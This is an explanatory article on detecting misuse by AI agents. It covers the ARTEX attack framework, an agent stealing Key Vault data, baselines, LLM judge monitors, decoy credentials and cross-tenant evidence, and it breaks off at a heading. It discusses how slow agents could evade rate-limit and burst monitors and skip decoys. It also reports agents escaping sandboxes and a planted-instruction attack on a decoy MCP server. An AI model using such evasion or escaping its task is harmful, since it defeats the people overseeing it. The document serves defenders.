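If one shared trait is enough to link two accounts, all five accounts form a single group. A and B share a card; B, C and D share address 2; and D and E share another card. But address 2 may belong to a commercial proxy that thousands of people use. D could be an ordinary customer of that proxy, and E could be a colleague of D whose subscription is on the same company card. E would lose access along with A, B and C despite sharing no trait with them.

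Linking two accounts only when they share at least two traits avoids wrongly grouping D and E with A, B and C. A and B share a card and the prompt, and B and C share an address and the prompt, but neither D nor E shares two traits with any of those three. The rule misses some real links, because an operator who gives every account its own card and address leaves only the prompt to compare.

A more flexible method weights each line by how rare the shared value is. Sharing a card with one other account is strong evidence, while sharing an address with 5,000 accounts is so weak that the provider may want to ignore it. Shared prompt text can also be weak evidence, because thousands of unrelated customers may use one popular program that puts the same instructions at the start of every request. Comparing whole groups also helps. Araña merges two groups only if the average distance between their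 members is small enough, so one accidental link between D and B can't pull in everyone connected to D.

The distance threshold is still hard to choose. When Islam and colleagues ran Araña at U2 with looser filters and a recalculated threshold, they found five new large clusters. One was an attack, one was harmless, and the other three mixed attackers with ordinary users. The new settings also missed two attacks that the original ones had found.

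Proxies create another problem because one account can carry many people's requests. Anthropic describes a single proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. The provider may be right to close all of those accounts because they are fraudulent, but it would be wrong to attribute every request to the operator behind the distillation. The Free Press Journal reports that one request in Moonshot's traffic asked whether a man tracked by hundreds of cameras in Chengdu was behaving abnormally. Anthropic thought the user was probably connected to the Chinese military. If the report is right, the question came from a user of Moonshot's chatbot who didn't know that Claude would answer it, and a system that judged whole accounts would have attributed it to Moonshot.

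For traffic like this, the provider has to group requests by content and timing before it groups accounts. It can also match its response to the strength of the link. If the only link is a shared address, the provider can ask the customer to verify their identity, which does limited harm if the link is false. Closing an account can stop a small company's work for days, so it should require at least one rare trait shared by the accounts, a person to review the evidence, and a way to appeal.

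## Telling misuse from an agent's ordinary work

Linking events to one operator doesn't show that the operator is doing anything wrong. An organisation's own agents also form tight groups in the log, because copies of one deployment behave alike. They do things that would look suspicious in a person's account, such as signing in at three in the morning, retrying a failed request within a second or visiting 300 databases before the working day starts.

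### Bots that pose as agents, and agents that look like people

Cequence, which sells bot protection, published figures in late 2026 showing that traffic is misidentified in both directions. Help Net Security's *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* describes an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits under the name of a well-known consumer agent in one October week. Every visit went to the sign-in page and returned an error. The visits were a credential-stuffing attack, about one and a half times as large as all the genuine agent traffic that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

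At a large telecom carrier, Cequence found an agent whose traffic looked like a person's. The traffic appeared in September, the day after a consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew within three weeks from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser, signed in, passed the second-factor check, read bills and put phones in shopping carts. When a new browser version came out, the carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt it, but its share of the agent's traffic rose from almost none to about 98 per cent in 48 hours. This suggests that one operator updated a whole fleet of browsers, but it doesn't show whether that operator meant harm. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the transactions as automated but harmless, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

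TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports a warning from Radware, another security vendor, that websites had long assumed good bots only read pages. An agent that books hotels also has to submit forms, so that assumption no longer helps sites tell good bots from bad ones. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bots Hide Behind AI Agent Names to Hunt for Secrets*, Cequence found that established agents took some action, such as signing in or buying, on 13 per cent of visits in November, up from 1.4 per cent in May. Visits with an action grew 3.4-fold, but part of the increase in their share came from a 73 per cent fall in read-only visits.

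Cequence advises sites to ignore the name a visitor gives and look at what it does during the session, since traffic that visits only the sign-in page and always fails to sign in is abuse. This test works for 414,210 visits to one marketplace. If the operator had spread those visits across 200,000 websites, each would have seen about two failed sign-ins that week, the same as from a customer who forgot a password.

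### From a leaked secret to a key vault in five minutes

ARTEX, the open-source framework that attackers took up in 2026, shows what agent-driven misuse looks like when nobody tries to hide it. Cybersecurity360's *Artex* and the Japanese technology site @IT both summarise an analysis that Microsoft published on 25 November. The framework works in a loop:

1. The operator names a target, and a model breaks the goal into objectives that the system can verify.
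2. A planner agent reads a graph of the machines and weaknesses found so far, and issues short instructions called intents.
3. Worker agents carry out the intents with a command line and ordinary testing tools, and add what they find to the graph.
4. Each addition prompts the planner to choose the next step, until the agents reach the goal or a set limit.
5. A reporter agent writes up the confirmed findings.

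This design is noisy because workers run in parallel, trying variations of the same technique, and a success immediately brings more workers. Microsoft considers the resulting bursts of activity the most reliable sign of ARTEX. The framework sometimes leaves one of two default names, "artex-enrich" or "norma", in the browser string, but attackers often change it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* reports that one password-spraying run by Storm-0940 caused more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, at up to 2,900 a minute. The group had earlier used passwords from CovertNetwork-1658, which tried most accounts once a day.

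A quieter case from Microsoft is more useful here because the attacker had a working credential. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets*, an article by the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, tells it in most detail. An agent found a client secret, which is in effect an application's password, in public code on GitHub. It used the secret to sign in and take data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's cloud store for keys and passwords. Arranged as a log, the case looks like this:

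| Step | Time | Where the victim could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches public GitHub and finds the secret | Start | Nowhere |
| Agent signs in to Entra ID as the application | Within five minutes | Sign-in log for application identities |
| A batch of key vault requests fails because it uses the wrong API version | Within five minutes | Key vault log, if the customer has turned it on |
| Agent repeats the requests with the right version and succeeds | About 28 seconds after the failures | Key vault log |
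| Data starts to leave the vault | Five minutes after the start | Key vault log |

GitGuardian says the agent belonged to an ARTEX campaign, but Cybersecurity360 says Microsoft attributed this case only to agentic software in general. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) adds that the five-minute figure comes from one observed case and is not an average. Microsoft has also reported that another group, which it calls Storm-3168, used the same route, carrying out agent-driven cloud attacks through compromised application identities.

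The 28-second correction attracted attention because nobody appears to have helped the agent. It is reasonable evidence that something adaptive made the correction, since a finished program normally has one API version written into it and would keep failing until a developer changed it. But it is poor evidence of misuse, because a legitimate agent that meets the same error will make the same correction, and so will a developer with the documentation open.

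Speed is not conclusive evidence either. In 27 cases of password-stealing malware that the security vendor Elastic examined, attackers logged in with the stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, according to Help Net Security's *An average of 8 minutes is all hackers need to log in*. Attackers therefore commonly use stolen credentials quickly, with or without an agent.

### Why the noise may not last

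On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that these frameworks "trade stealth for speed", according to Help Net Security. They send a lot of traffic and probe nearly everything they come across, which makes them easier for defenders to spot. The NCSC cautioned that developers may later build quieter frameworks. Google had said much the same eight days earlier and expected stealth to increase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

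Some official advice on detection assumes that attacks are noisy. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends better detection of automated intrusions and gives high-volume bursts as its example. The NCSC's eight-point plan, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises, includes rate limits for each account, API token and session. These measures suit ARTEX with its default settings, but an agent with many credentials can spread its activity across accounts so that each one stays under its limit.

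Suppose the attacker in the key vault case had worked slowly. The agent signs in on 3 November, sends one failing request on the 9th, corrects it on the 10th, and then reads one secret every other day until Christmas. The burst and the 28-second correction are gone. The only remaining signs of misuse are that the application signed in from an unfamiliar place and read secrets it may never have read before.

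### Signals that a valid credential can still give

**First use of a dormant credential.** In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64 per cent still worked, according to Help Net Security. Nobody is likely to miss a dormant key, so an attacker can use it without interfering with the owner's work. A secondary account, *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*, describes a case at the security company Barracuda that began with an unused cloud key and reached about ten cloud accounts in 44 hours before it was detected.

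When a dormant credential is used again, the usual innocent explanation is a job that seldom runs. If an organisation has 30 quarterly jobs and treats credentials as dormant after 90 days without use, it will get up to 120 false alarms a year from those jobs alone. Raising the limit to 100 days removes nearly all of them. Yearly jobs and recovery drills need a list of expected dates. A better solution is to disable dormant credentials and require owners to request them back, because any attempt to use a disabled credential is much harder to explain as ordinary work. The detector also has to store each credential's last-used date separately from the log, because 30 days of logs can't distinguish a key unused for six weeks from one unused for four years.

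**Use from outside the agent's normal host.** A hosted agent usually runs on a small set of machines, so its credential should rarely be used elsewhere. But the platform may move the agent to another region after a fault, or a developer may copy the credential to a laptop for testing. The network address is the weakest check, since an attacker may send traffic through the victim's own addresses. A machine identity or key fingerprint is better.

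**Many credentials from one running process.** An agent normally needs its own credential and perhaps a few others that a broker has issued for the task. A process that presents 40 is probably working through a store of them. Elastic found an intrusion in which commands executed through the ChatGPT desktop application read an internal infrastructure document and then opened the user's saved passwords. Credential brokers, backup software and programs that change passwords on a schedule all handle many credentials legitimately, but an organisation should know which of its processes do this. The count must be of underlying credentials rather than tokens, because an agent may renew its token many times a day.

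**A validity check followed by no other activity may indicate misuse.** Someone with thousands of stolen keys first has to find out which ones work. In Amazon's cloud, they can call GetCallerIdentity, which returns the account a key belongs to and requires no permissions. A normal program may make the same call when it starts, but then it goes on to do its job. If a key is used for this call and then not used for the next hour, somebody may have put it on a list for later.

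Defenders also test whether exposed keys still work, and their tests leave the same trace. GitGuardian's retest is one example, and Infobae notes that GitHub offers its own checks. The test an analyst sees may therefore have come from a friendly scanner. But an outside scanner can only test a key it has found, so the organisation should replace the key whoever tested it, which makes this signal unusually practical.

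One export of ten rows is unremarkable, but an export of ten rows from each of 60 services may be an attempt to stay below 60 separate limits. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) mentions Storm-0940's attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 tenants in the ConnectWise compromise, which followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. Licence counts, compliance audits and backup checks also repeat a small action across many services, and organisations buy agents to do that kind of work. A legitimate sweep usually has a task identifier and an owner, and it covers the whole of some list. A sweep that skips the test systems and visits only those with customer data is worth asking about.

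A sign-in with a credential type that the agent should not use can indicate misuse. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, a service for building and hosting agents, gives each agent an identity that should sign in with a certificate or a federated credential. With a federated credential, the platform confirms the agent's identity, so there is no long-lived secret to steal. Datadog's *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* describes a rule that searches the application sign-in log for agent identities whose credential type is `clientSecret`. The analyst then checks whether the agent is currently deployed, whether it normally uses that application and resource, and whether the IP address and country are expected.

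This rule would flag both a developer who added a secret for a quick test and an attacker who added one to keep access. @IT reports ARTEX cases in which attackers added credentials to applications. The rule would probably not have caught the key vault intrusion, because ordinary applications often use client secrets and nothing in the accounts of that case suggests that the identity belonged to an agent. Datadog gives no false-alarm rate.

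One sign of misuse is access that the task does not need. In November the software company WorkOS confirmed that a researcher's agent had broken into one of its internal sales applications. The researcher was using ARTEX for a security benchmark when the agent escaped its isolated test environment. A benchmark does not need a real company's customer data, yet WorkOS admitted it had been slow to detect the agent's requests.

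The limits of a task are often less obvious. GitGuardian gave an ARTEX build a simulated repository with nine planted credentials. Some prompts asked the agent to look for secrets, while others asked only for a security assessment of the repository. In every run where it investigated, the agent found eight of the nine, and it started searching within 6 to 13 seconds even when the prompt never mentioned credentials. That is sensible work for a security assessment. The model then declined to use the credentials it found, which suggests a practical boundary. Reading a file that contains a password may be part of the task, but signing in with a credential that the broker never issued for the task very rarely is.

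### Which signals survive a delay of weeks

Delay removes the signals that depend on tempo and leaves most of the others, provided that the detector remembers enough:

| Signal | If the steps take weeks | What the detector must keep |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of requests | Disappears | Nothing helps |
| Failed request corrected in seconds | Hard to notice | Failures, matched with later successes by the same credential |
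| First use of a dormant credential | Survives, but happens only once | Last-used dates, and an open case until somebody explains the use |
| Use from an unfamiliar host | Survives | Usual hosts for each credential |
| Many credentials from one process | Disappears if the process restarts | Counts by deployment or machine |
| Validity check followed by nothing | Survives and may become clearer | The check, and any use in the next hour |
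| Same small action across services | Survives in a long window | Actions and arguments from every service |
| Wrong credential type | Survives at every sign-in | Credential type |
| Access the task does not need | Survives at every access | Task record and arguments |

A dormant credential needs the most care because it is no longer dormant by the second day of misuse. After a month of one read every other day, its history looks like that of a small, regular job. A detector that checks only for recent activity will no longer take into account the one suspicious event, which was the first use after dormancy.

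Several of these signals detect only outsiders. An organisation's own agent uses the right type of credential from the right machine, and the credential is in use every day. If that agent strays from its task, the analyst can look only for repeated small actions, unneeded access and perhaps an unusual number of credentials. An AI provider looking for one customer with many accounts usually has even fewer signals, because it doesn't know what task the customer has given the agent or which machines the customer normally uses.

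### A baseline for each agent and task

Most of the signals compare an event with what is normal for the agent, which has to be measured separately from what is normal for the person it works for. Mike Nichols of Elastic points out that when an attacker controls an agent, its activity looks exactly like that of the employee who installed it. If the agent and the employee share a sign-in, the baseline combines their activity, and nothing that either of them normally does will stand out.

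A workable baseline takes a few steps to build:

1. Group finished tasks by deployment and kind of task, such as "backup-check, nightly run". Single copies of an agent don't live long enough.
2. For each task, record the services, kinds of data, actions, hosts and credential types, and how many records the agent read.
3. Collect tasks over at least one full business cycle, including a month end, and leave out known incidents.
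4. For quantities, set a range from past tasks. For categories, keep a list of what has occurred.
5. Record the versions of the model, instructions and tools with every task.

Lists of categories need a check before anyone uses them for alerts, because even a well-behaved agent keeps doing new things. The Good–Turing estimate puts the chance that the next action is of a kind never seen before at roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of actions. Suppose the backup-checking agent has made 6,000 checks over 20 nights, and 12 combinations of service and action appear only once in its log. The chance of a new combination is then 12/6,000, or 0.2 per cent per check. At 300 checks a night, that averages 0.6 new combinations a night, so an alert on every new combination would go off on nearly half of all nights with no misuse at all. Broader categories, such as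 "payroll data, read" in place of the name of each table, reduce these false alerts.

A new agent has no baseline, and acquiring one takes longer than it might seem. If an agent has completed n tasks without ever opening payroll data, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence:

| Tasks completed without payroll access | Highest plausible rate of legitimate payroll access |
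|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that does one such task a day needs ten months to reach 300, if its tasks are independent and nobody changes it, but somebody usually will. A new model may solve the same problem differently, and one added tool can give the agent access to a service it has never used. The telecom carrier's visitor was harmless, yet its traffic grew at least 190-fold in three weeks. Normal behaviour also changes with the season. Cequence found that 3 per cent of agent visits ended in a purchase during early holiday sales in November, against 0.2 per cent normally, so a baseline from October would have made the purchase rate of honest shoppers' agents look 15 times too high.

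The organisation can judge a new or changed agent by what it should do instead of what it has done. The person who deploys the agent lists the services and kinds of data that the task requires, and any use of something outside the list raises an alert from the first day. The organisation can also run the new version on a few hundred old tasks in a copy of its systems and use the results as a provisional baseline. Either method also helps keep misuse out of the baseline if the agent misbehaves from its first day.

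### Comparing actions with the stated purpose

A written list can't cover every legitimate step, so some detectors compare each action with the purpose of the task. Usually, a second language model receives the assignment and the proposed or completed action, and checks whether the action serves the assignment. For task T-481, the nightly backup check, the model should flag sharing a signed contract with an outside address even if no rule mentions contracts.

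Whether a detector is useful for rare misuse depends mostly on its false-alarm rate. Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which five are improper, and the detector catches 90 per cent of improper actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of proper ones. On an average day it would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 4.5 true ones. For half of its alarms to be true, it could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 proper actions.

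Demonstrating such a low rate requires a very large test set. By the same 3/n rule, a detector that raises no false alarms on 1,000 legitimate actions may still have a false-alarm rate of up to 0.3 per cent, or 300 false alarms a day in this organisation. To support a claim of one in 22,000, it would have to process about 67,000 legitimate actions without a false alarm. Anyone reading an error rate in a study or sales brochure should therefore check first how many legitimate actions the testers used, and then whether those actions resemble the organisation's own.

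Adding up the flags over a whole task helps only if the detector is already accurate. Over ten nights, T-481 involves about 3,000 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector flags about 30 of them by mistake, give or take five, so four improper actions are too few to stand out from the normal variation. With a rate of 0.01 per cent, it flags 0.3 by mistake on average, and only about one such task in 280 would get three or more flags by chance. The four improper actions would then usually make the task stand out.

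A detector that compares an agent's actions with its assignment is less useful when the assignment is vague. "Look after the databases" would justify almost any action. The wording should come from the person who assigned the job, since an agent that has followed a planted instruction may describe its purpose to match that instruction. Showing the judging model only the action and its arguments is safer than showing it the full text the agent has been reading, which may also contain instructions aimed at the judge. An outsider using a stolen key has no assignment on record, so the judging model has nothing to compare the action with.

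Some improper actions fit the purpose. Reading two rows of a customer table can confirm that a backup contains data, so a detector that evaluates T-481's customer read in isolation should probably let it pass. Misuse may show only in which rows the agent reads over many nights. A legitimate check would read the first two rows each time, or two at random. If the rows repeatedly belong to customers with large balances, the analyst has a reason to open the agent trace and find out how the agent chose them.

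## Planting decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a password, key or account that the company plants and that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use of it raises an alert. The company can plant decoy records in the same way. If an analyst suspects that an agent is seeking out customers with large balances, the company can add a few invented ones to the customer table and see whether the agent reads them.

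Decoys suit slow misuse because they get almost no ordinary use. In the earlier example, a cumulative sum took about 11 days to detect 20 extra failed sign-ins a day among 500 ordinary ones. If innocent software touches a decoy once in two years, the chance of an innocent touch on any given day is about 1 in 730, so a single touch is worth investigating. A touch is equally strong evidence if the attacker waits a month between attempts, although the alert comes later.

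### Kinds of decoy and how they report

| Decoy | What triggers it | Where the alert comes from |
|---|---|---|
| False API key in a code repository or settings file | Any request with the key, even a check that it works | Log of the service that issued the key |
| Unused account in the staff directory | Any sign-in attempt, including a failed one | Identity provider's sign-in log |
| False passwords stored beside the real one | A sign-in with one of them | A separate checking server |
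| Imitation service, such as a fake database | Any connection | The imitation service's own log |

A decoy key needs no permissions, because an attacker can test it with a GetCallerIdentity call, which works without any and still appears in the log. However, an Amazon key's identifier reveals which cloud account the key belongs to, so a careful attacker can recognise keys from a well-known decoy service without trying them. The company should issue its decoys from an account that could plausibly be its own.

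Unused decoy accounts help detect password spraying. If 20 of an organisation's 10,000 accounts are decoys, a spray of one guess per account per day produces 20 alerts a day. This works only if the attacker has the decoys' usernames, so those usernames must appear wherever attackers collect them.

Unused network addresses can also serve as decoys. In IT Brew's *What's the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?*, Nick Biasini of the security group Cisco Talos suggests sending all traffic for unused internal addresses to one place. Any scan that appears there would probably deserve investigation.

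Ari Juels and Ronald Rivest proposed the false passwords in *Honeywords* (2013), as a defence against thieves who steal a file of scrambled passwords and work out the originals:

1. For each account, the login server stores, say, 20 scrambled passwords. One is real, and the other 19 are honeywords, which are false but plausible.
2. A separate server, the honeychecker, stores only the position of the real one.
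3. When someone signs in, the login server finds which of the 20 matches and sends its position to the honeychecker.
4. If the position is wrong, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

A thief who unscrambles all 20 passwords and picks one at random has a 95 per cent chance of setting off the alarm. Trying this on two accounts raises the chance to 99.75 per cent, even if the attempts are a year apart. But the false passwords have to look as likely as the real one. If the real password contains the name of the owner's dog and the others are random words, an agent that has read the owner's social media page can probably pick it out. Honeywords also don't help if malware captures the password as the owner types it.

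### The chance of touching a decoy

Suppose that an attacker has N credentials, of which D are decoys, and tries n of them at random without repeating any. The chance of touching at least one decoy is:

```
P = 1 − (N−D)/N × (N−D−1)/(N−1) × ... × (N−D−n+1)/(N−n+1)
```

Each fraction is the chance that one more attempt misses every decoy. With 20 decoys among 1,000 credentials, the first attempt has a 980/1,000 chance of missing, the second 979/999, and so on. Over 50 attempts the fractions multiply to about 0.355, so the attacker has about a 64.5 per cent chance of touching at least one decoy. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − D/N)ⁿ gives 63.6 per cent, which is close enough for planning.

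| Decoys among 1,000 credentials | 10 tried | 50 tried | 100 tried | 200 tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.7% | 41.0% | 67.3% |
| 20 | 18.4% | 64.5% | 88.1% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 40.3% | 92.8% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 65.3% | 99.6% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Time doesn't appear in the formula. Fifty attempts in an afternoon and 50 in a year have the same chance of touching a decoy.

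The attacker may still do a lot of damage before trying a decoy. On average, the first decoy comes up at attempt (N+1)/(D+1), here 1,001/21, or about 48. At one credential a day, the attacker would use about 47 real credentials over nearly seven weeks before the first alert. Doubling the decoys to 40 would roughly halve both figures. An attacker who needs only ten credentials is harder to catch, because a 90 per cent chance of detection would require about 205 decoys among the 1,000.

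### When the agent chooses its targets

The formula assumes that the attacker picks credentials at random, but a language model can read their names, dates and surroundings before it tries any. If 18 of the 20 decoys have never been used and the agent skips credentials with no recent activity, only two decoys remain among 982 candidates. The chance of detection over 50 attempts then falls from 64.5 per cent to about 10 per cent.

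An agent's preference for certain credentials can also make it easier to catch. If the agent shortlists 100 credentials with "prod" in their names (a common abbreviation for live systems) and all 20 decoys are on that list, ten attempts have about a 90 per cent chance of hitting a decoy, compared with 18 per cent if it picks at random from the whole store. The company should therefore estimate how attractive its decoys are, perhaps by giving a test agent the whole store and recording which credentials it tries first.

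An organisation's own agent uses the credentials that its broker issues, so it rarely chooses from a store and will touch a decoy only if it starts looking for other credentials. Decoys are even less useful to an AI provider whose customer spreads misuse over many accounts, because the customer already controls those accounts. The provider could plant false API keys for its own service, but these would catch only operators who also use stolen keys.

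### ARTEX agents at Amazon's decoys

Much of the published evidence on agents and decoys comes from MadPot, Amazon's worldwide network of imitation services. CJ Moses of Amazon reports that from 3 October to 5 November 2026, MadPot received requests from ARTEX agents that contained their "operating memory", the agents' own working records of attacks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that these decoys were posing as popular services for reaching language models. The agents probably mistook the decoys for real model services and so sent Amazon their notes, since an agent's software normally sends the model its instructions and notes with every request.

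The main campaign stole keys for AI services from exposed applications, checked that they worked, and pooled them to run more searches. Its operators told the agents to work through countries in a fixed order, to prefer companies' live sites to personal projects, and to grade every stolen credential by whether it worked and what it gave access to. An agent can't grade a key without trying it, so a decoy key on one of the preferred sites would probably have raised an alert when it was tested, even if nobody used it again.

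Amazon could not independently verify every outcome in the records, according to Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms*. The records listed hundreds of targets, but Cybernews stresses that the attackers did not necessarily break into all of them. An agent may also record a success that never happened. Amazon had only moderate confidence in linking the attackers to China. Its sensors recorded only agents that came to them, so the findings can't show how many recognised a decoy and stayed away.

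In another case, which Amazon presented on 3 December, an agent connected to a decoy MCP server that offered tools for obtaining cloud credentials. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the agent identified the right tool in 348 milliseconds and tested the fake credentials within ten seconds. Over 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions, including five different attempts to take data out. Amazon concluded with moderate confidence that the agent was autonomous. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) explains that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools, and that a fixed script could not have called them.

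A single interaction with a decoy means much less on the open internet than inside a company's network. MadPot has tens of thousands of sensors and records nearly 2 billion malicious interactions a day, which is at least about 20,000 per sensor. A new AI decoy typically receives its first attack within 107 minutes, according to Clubic. A company that puts an imitation service online should therefore expect attacks within hours from people scanning the internet. A connection to the same service from inside the company's network is much rarer and deserves an immediate look.

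### Decoys that an agent reads but never uses

In GitGuardian's test with an ARTEX build, the agent found eight of nine planted credentials, which exposes a gap in most of these designs. The credentials were in settings files, old versions of the code and side branches, and the build had no dedicated secret scanner. Help Net Security says the agent searched with git and grep, two everyday developer tools, and recovered an Amazon key that had been removed in the next code change after it was added.

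The model then declined to use any of them. If all nine had been decoys that alert only on use, none would have raised an alert, even though the agent had collected eight. An attacker could try those eight later, with a different model or by hand.

Detecting that an agent has read a decoy is harder. A single command copies a whole repository with its history, so the code-hosting site's log shows one download but not which files the agent opened. A company can search its own agents' traces for the text of each decoy, which appears in a tool result as soon as an agent reads it, but it can't search the traces of an outsider's agent.

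Reading a decoy credential is also weaker evidence of misuse than using one, since a legitimate security assessment may turn up the same credentials. Reads are worth recording as background in case someone uses one of the decoys a month later.

### What Microsoft and the security agencies recommend

In its analysis of ARTEX on 25 November, Microsoft recommended several kinds of deception. @IT lists imitation services, planted credentials, tarpits (which answer very slowly to waste an attacker's time) and "fake wins" (false signs of success that lead an agent to stop). Microsoft reported less attack traffic and high-precision detection as a result. High precision means that few alerts were false, but it doesn't measure how many attackers avoided the decoys. Microsoft also sells the decoy product it gives as an example. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are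 now actively using* adds that Microsoft wants decoys to draw attacks away from real systems.

Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre expects agents to run into decoys because they currently favor speed over stealth, according to Help Net Security. That reasoning would not apply to a patient agent that accesses only what it needs. Tarpits, which deliberately delay their replies, would hardly affect such an agent either, since a ten-minute delay makes little difference if it already waits a day between attempts. A planted credential can still expose the agent if the agent chooses to use it.

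### Placement and upkeep

The UK's NCSC advises placing decoys where no legitimate user would go, Infosecurity Magazine reports. They must also be somewhere an attacker would look, such as an old settings file, a forgotten code branch or a retired project's notes.

Each location should have its own decoy. If someone uses the decoy key that a company planted in its backup server's settings file, the company knows that the file has leaked and can replace every real key in it. If the company had copied the same decoy to 20 places, it would have to check all 20.

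A decoy can also give warning long before the main damage. SC Media's *'LLM hijacking' of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers* describes a 2024 experiment in which the security firm Permiso deliberately leaked an Amazon key on GitHub. Attackers tried the key within minutes, but heavy use began only about 40 days later, when the account processed more than 75,000 prompts in two days. Amazon noticed the leak on the first day and restricted the key a few weeks later. Anyone who plants a key in public should expect the issuer to interfere with it, and should check that using it still triggers an alert.

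Routine maintenance can disable decoys inside a company. A clean-up of dormant credentials may delete them, or a change to the logs may break the alert without anyone noticing. Someone should use each decoy on purpose every few months to confirm that the alert arrives. If the company replaces its real keys every 90 days, it has to replace the decoys too, or an agent can sort the keys by date and skip the oldest.

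Imitation services need the most care, because attackers can tamper with them. In August 2026 an intruder tried to plant tool descriptions with hidden instructions on one of Amazon's decoy MCP servers, according to Computertrends. No agent loaded them. A company that runs such a decoy should make sure its own agents can't connect to it and pick up instructions like these.

### False alarms from scanners and agents

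Most false alarms will probably come from the company's own security tools. A secret scanner that runs weekly and tests every key it finds would set off 20 decoy keys each time, producing 1,040 alerts a year. Exempting the scanner completely is risky, because an attacker who took it over could then use the decoys without raising an alert. A narrower exemption would cover only the scanner's own machine and key during its scheduled run, and allow one test per decoy.

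The company needs a list of its decoys to do this, and the list is valuable to an attacker. Agents should not be able to read it, and the scanner can use hashes of the keys instead of the keys.

### What a touched decoy proves

Use of a decoy key proves that somebody or something obtained the key and presented it to the service. It doesn't show when the key leaked or whether whoever used it also stole it, because stolen credentials change hands. Later actions are often better evidence of intent. The agent on Amazon's decoy server set up scheduled tasks to keep its access and tried five ways of taking data out, which is much harder to explain innocently than its first contact with the server.

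With a company's own agent, the investigator can read the trace, which may show that a user asked the agent to test some keys or that a planted instruction told it to look for them. The agent may also have been stuck on its task. Eric Brandwine of Amazon says that defenders' own agents start trying absurd things when given an impossible task, such as breaking out of their sandboxes (isolated test environments) and looking for more keys, according to Computertrends. An agent like that has left its task and should lose its access, but there may be no attacker.

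The wording around a decoy affects how much its use proves. If the company plants a key in a file that says "agents should use this key for the reports database", an agent that uses it has followed what looked like a legitimate instruction. Using a key that has no such instruction, from a file the task gave the agent no reason to open, is much better evidence that the agent went beyond its task.

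## Combining evidence from several services and organisations

An attacker who touches a decoy alerts only the company that planted it. If an attacker signs in once at each of 2,000 companies, most may have no decoy that the attacker would touch, and none can see what happened at the others. Somebody therefore has to compare records from many companies. An attack in October 2026 shows what that comparison can add.

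### One vendor's credentials tried at thousands of tenants

ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, the outside firms that run computer systems for smaller businesses. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' email and files from Microsoft 365. An administrator at each customer approves the product once, which creates an application identity in that customer's tenant. The vendor's credential then works in every tenant where an administrator has approved the application, as the security firm Huntress pointed out in a statement quoted by iTnews (2026).

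An attacker obtained credentials for several ConnectWise applications, and ConnectWise has not explained how. Microsoft blames Storm-0940, a group that had earlier used passwords from CovertNetwork-1658. According to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*, the group tried the stolen credentials at more than 2,250 tenants. It made over 200 of the sign-ins in less than four minutes, using four credentials. The attack was fast overall, at about one sign-in per second, but so spread out that an individual tenant may have received only one or two.

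Huntress monitors many small companies' tenants and saw part of the sweep. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* reports Huntress's finding that on 15 October, between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC, the backup application signed in to one tenant after another from a hosting company's address. The sign-ins came a few seconds apart and in a fixed order. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that the application's legitimate traffic comes from inside Microsoft's cloud.

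| Observation | One customer | A firm that watches many tenants |
|---|---|---|
| The backup application signs in successfully | Visible, and normal | Visible, and normal |
| The sign-in comes from an unfamiliar hosting company | Visible in the log for application identities | Visible |
| The same address appears in many tenants within hours | Not visible | Visible |
| The tenants follow a fixed order | Not visible | Visible |

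The second row means a careful customer could have caught the attack alone. Many customers presumably didn't check that log, and one who did would still have had to decide whether ConnectWise had simply moved to a new server.

The order in which tenants are accessed is useful evidence because a pattern in it can still be seen when the sign-ins are far apart or only some of them are visible. Ten tenants have 3,628,800 possible orders, so ten unrelated sign-ins would very rarely arrive in alphabetical order by chance. An attacker working through a sorted list produces the same order at one tenant a day as at one a second. A firm that watches only some of the tenants still sees its own customers in sorted order, since removing names from a sorted list leaves the rest sorted.

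But a legitimate backup job may also work through a sorted list. The order shows that one program made the sign-ins, and the address suggests that the program was not ConnectWise's. A planned server move would also make the same unfamiliar address appear in hundreds of tenants at once, so that pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. ConnectWise could rule out a move by checking the address against a list of its own servers, but it cannot see into customers' tenants, so someone else must tell it which address to check.

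Microsoft attributes the attack to ARTEX agents, while Huntress describes a script working from a target list. Both may be right, since an agent can write a script and run it.

### The password spray that failed

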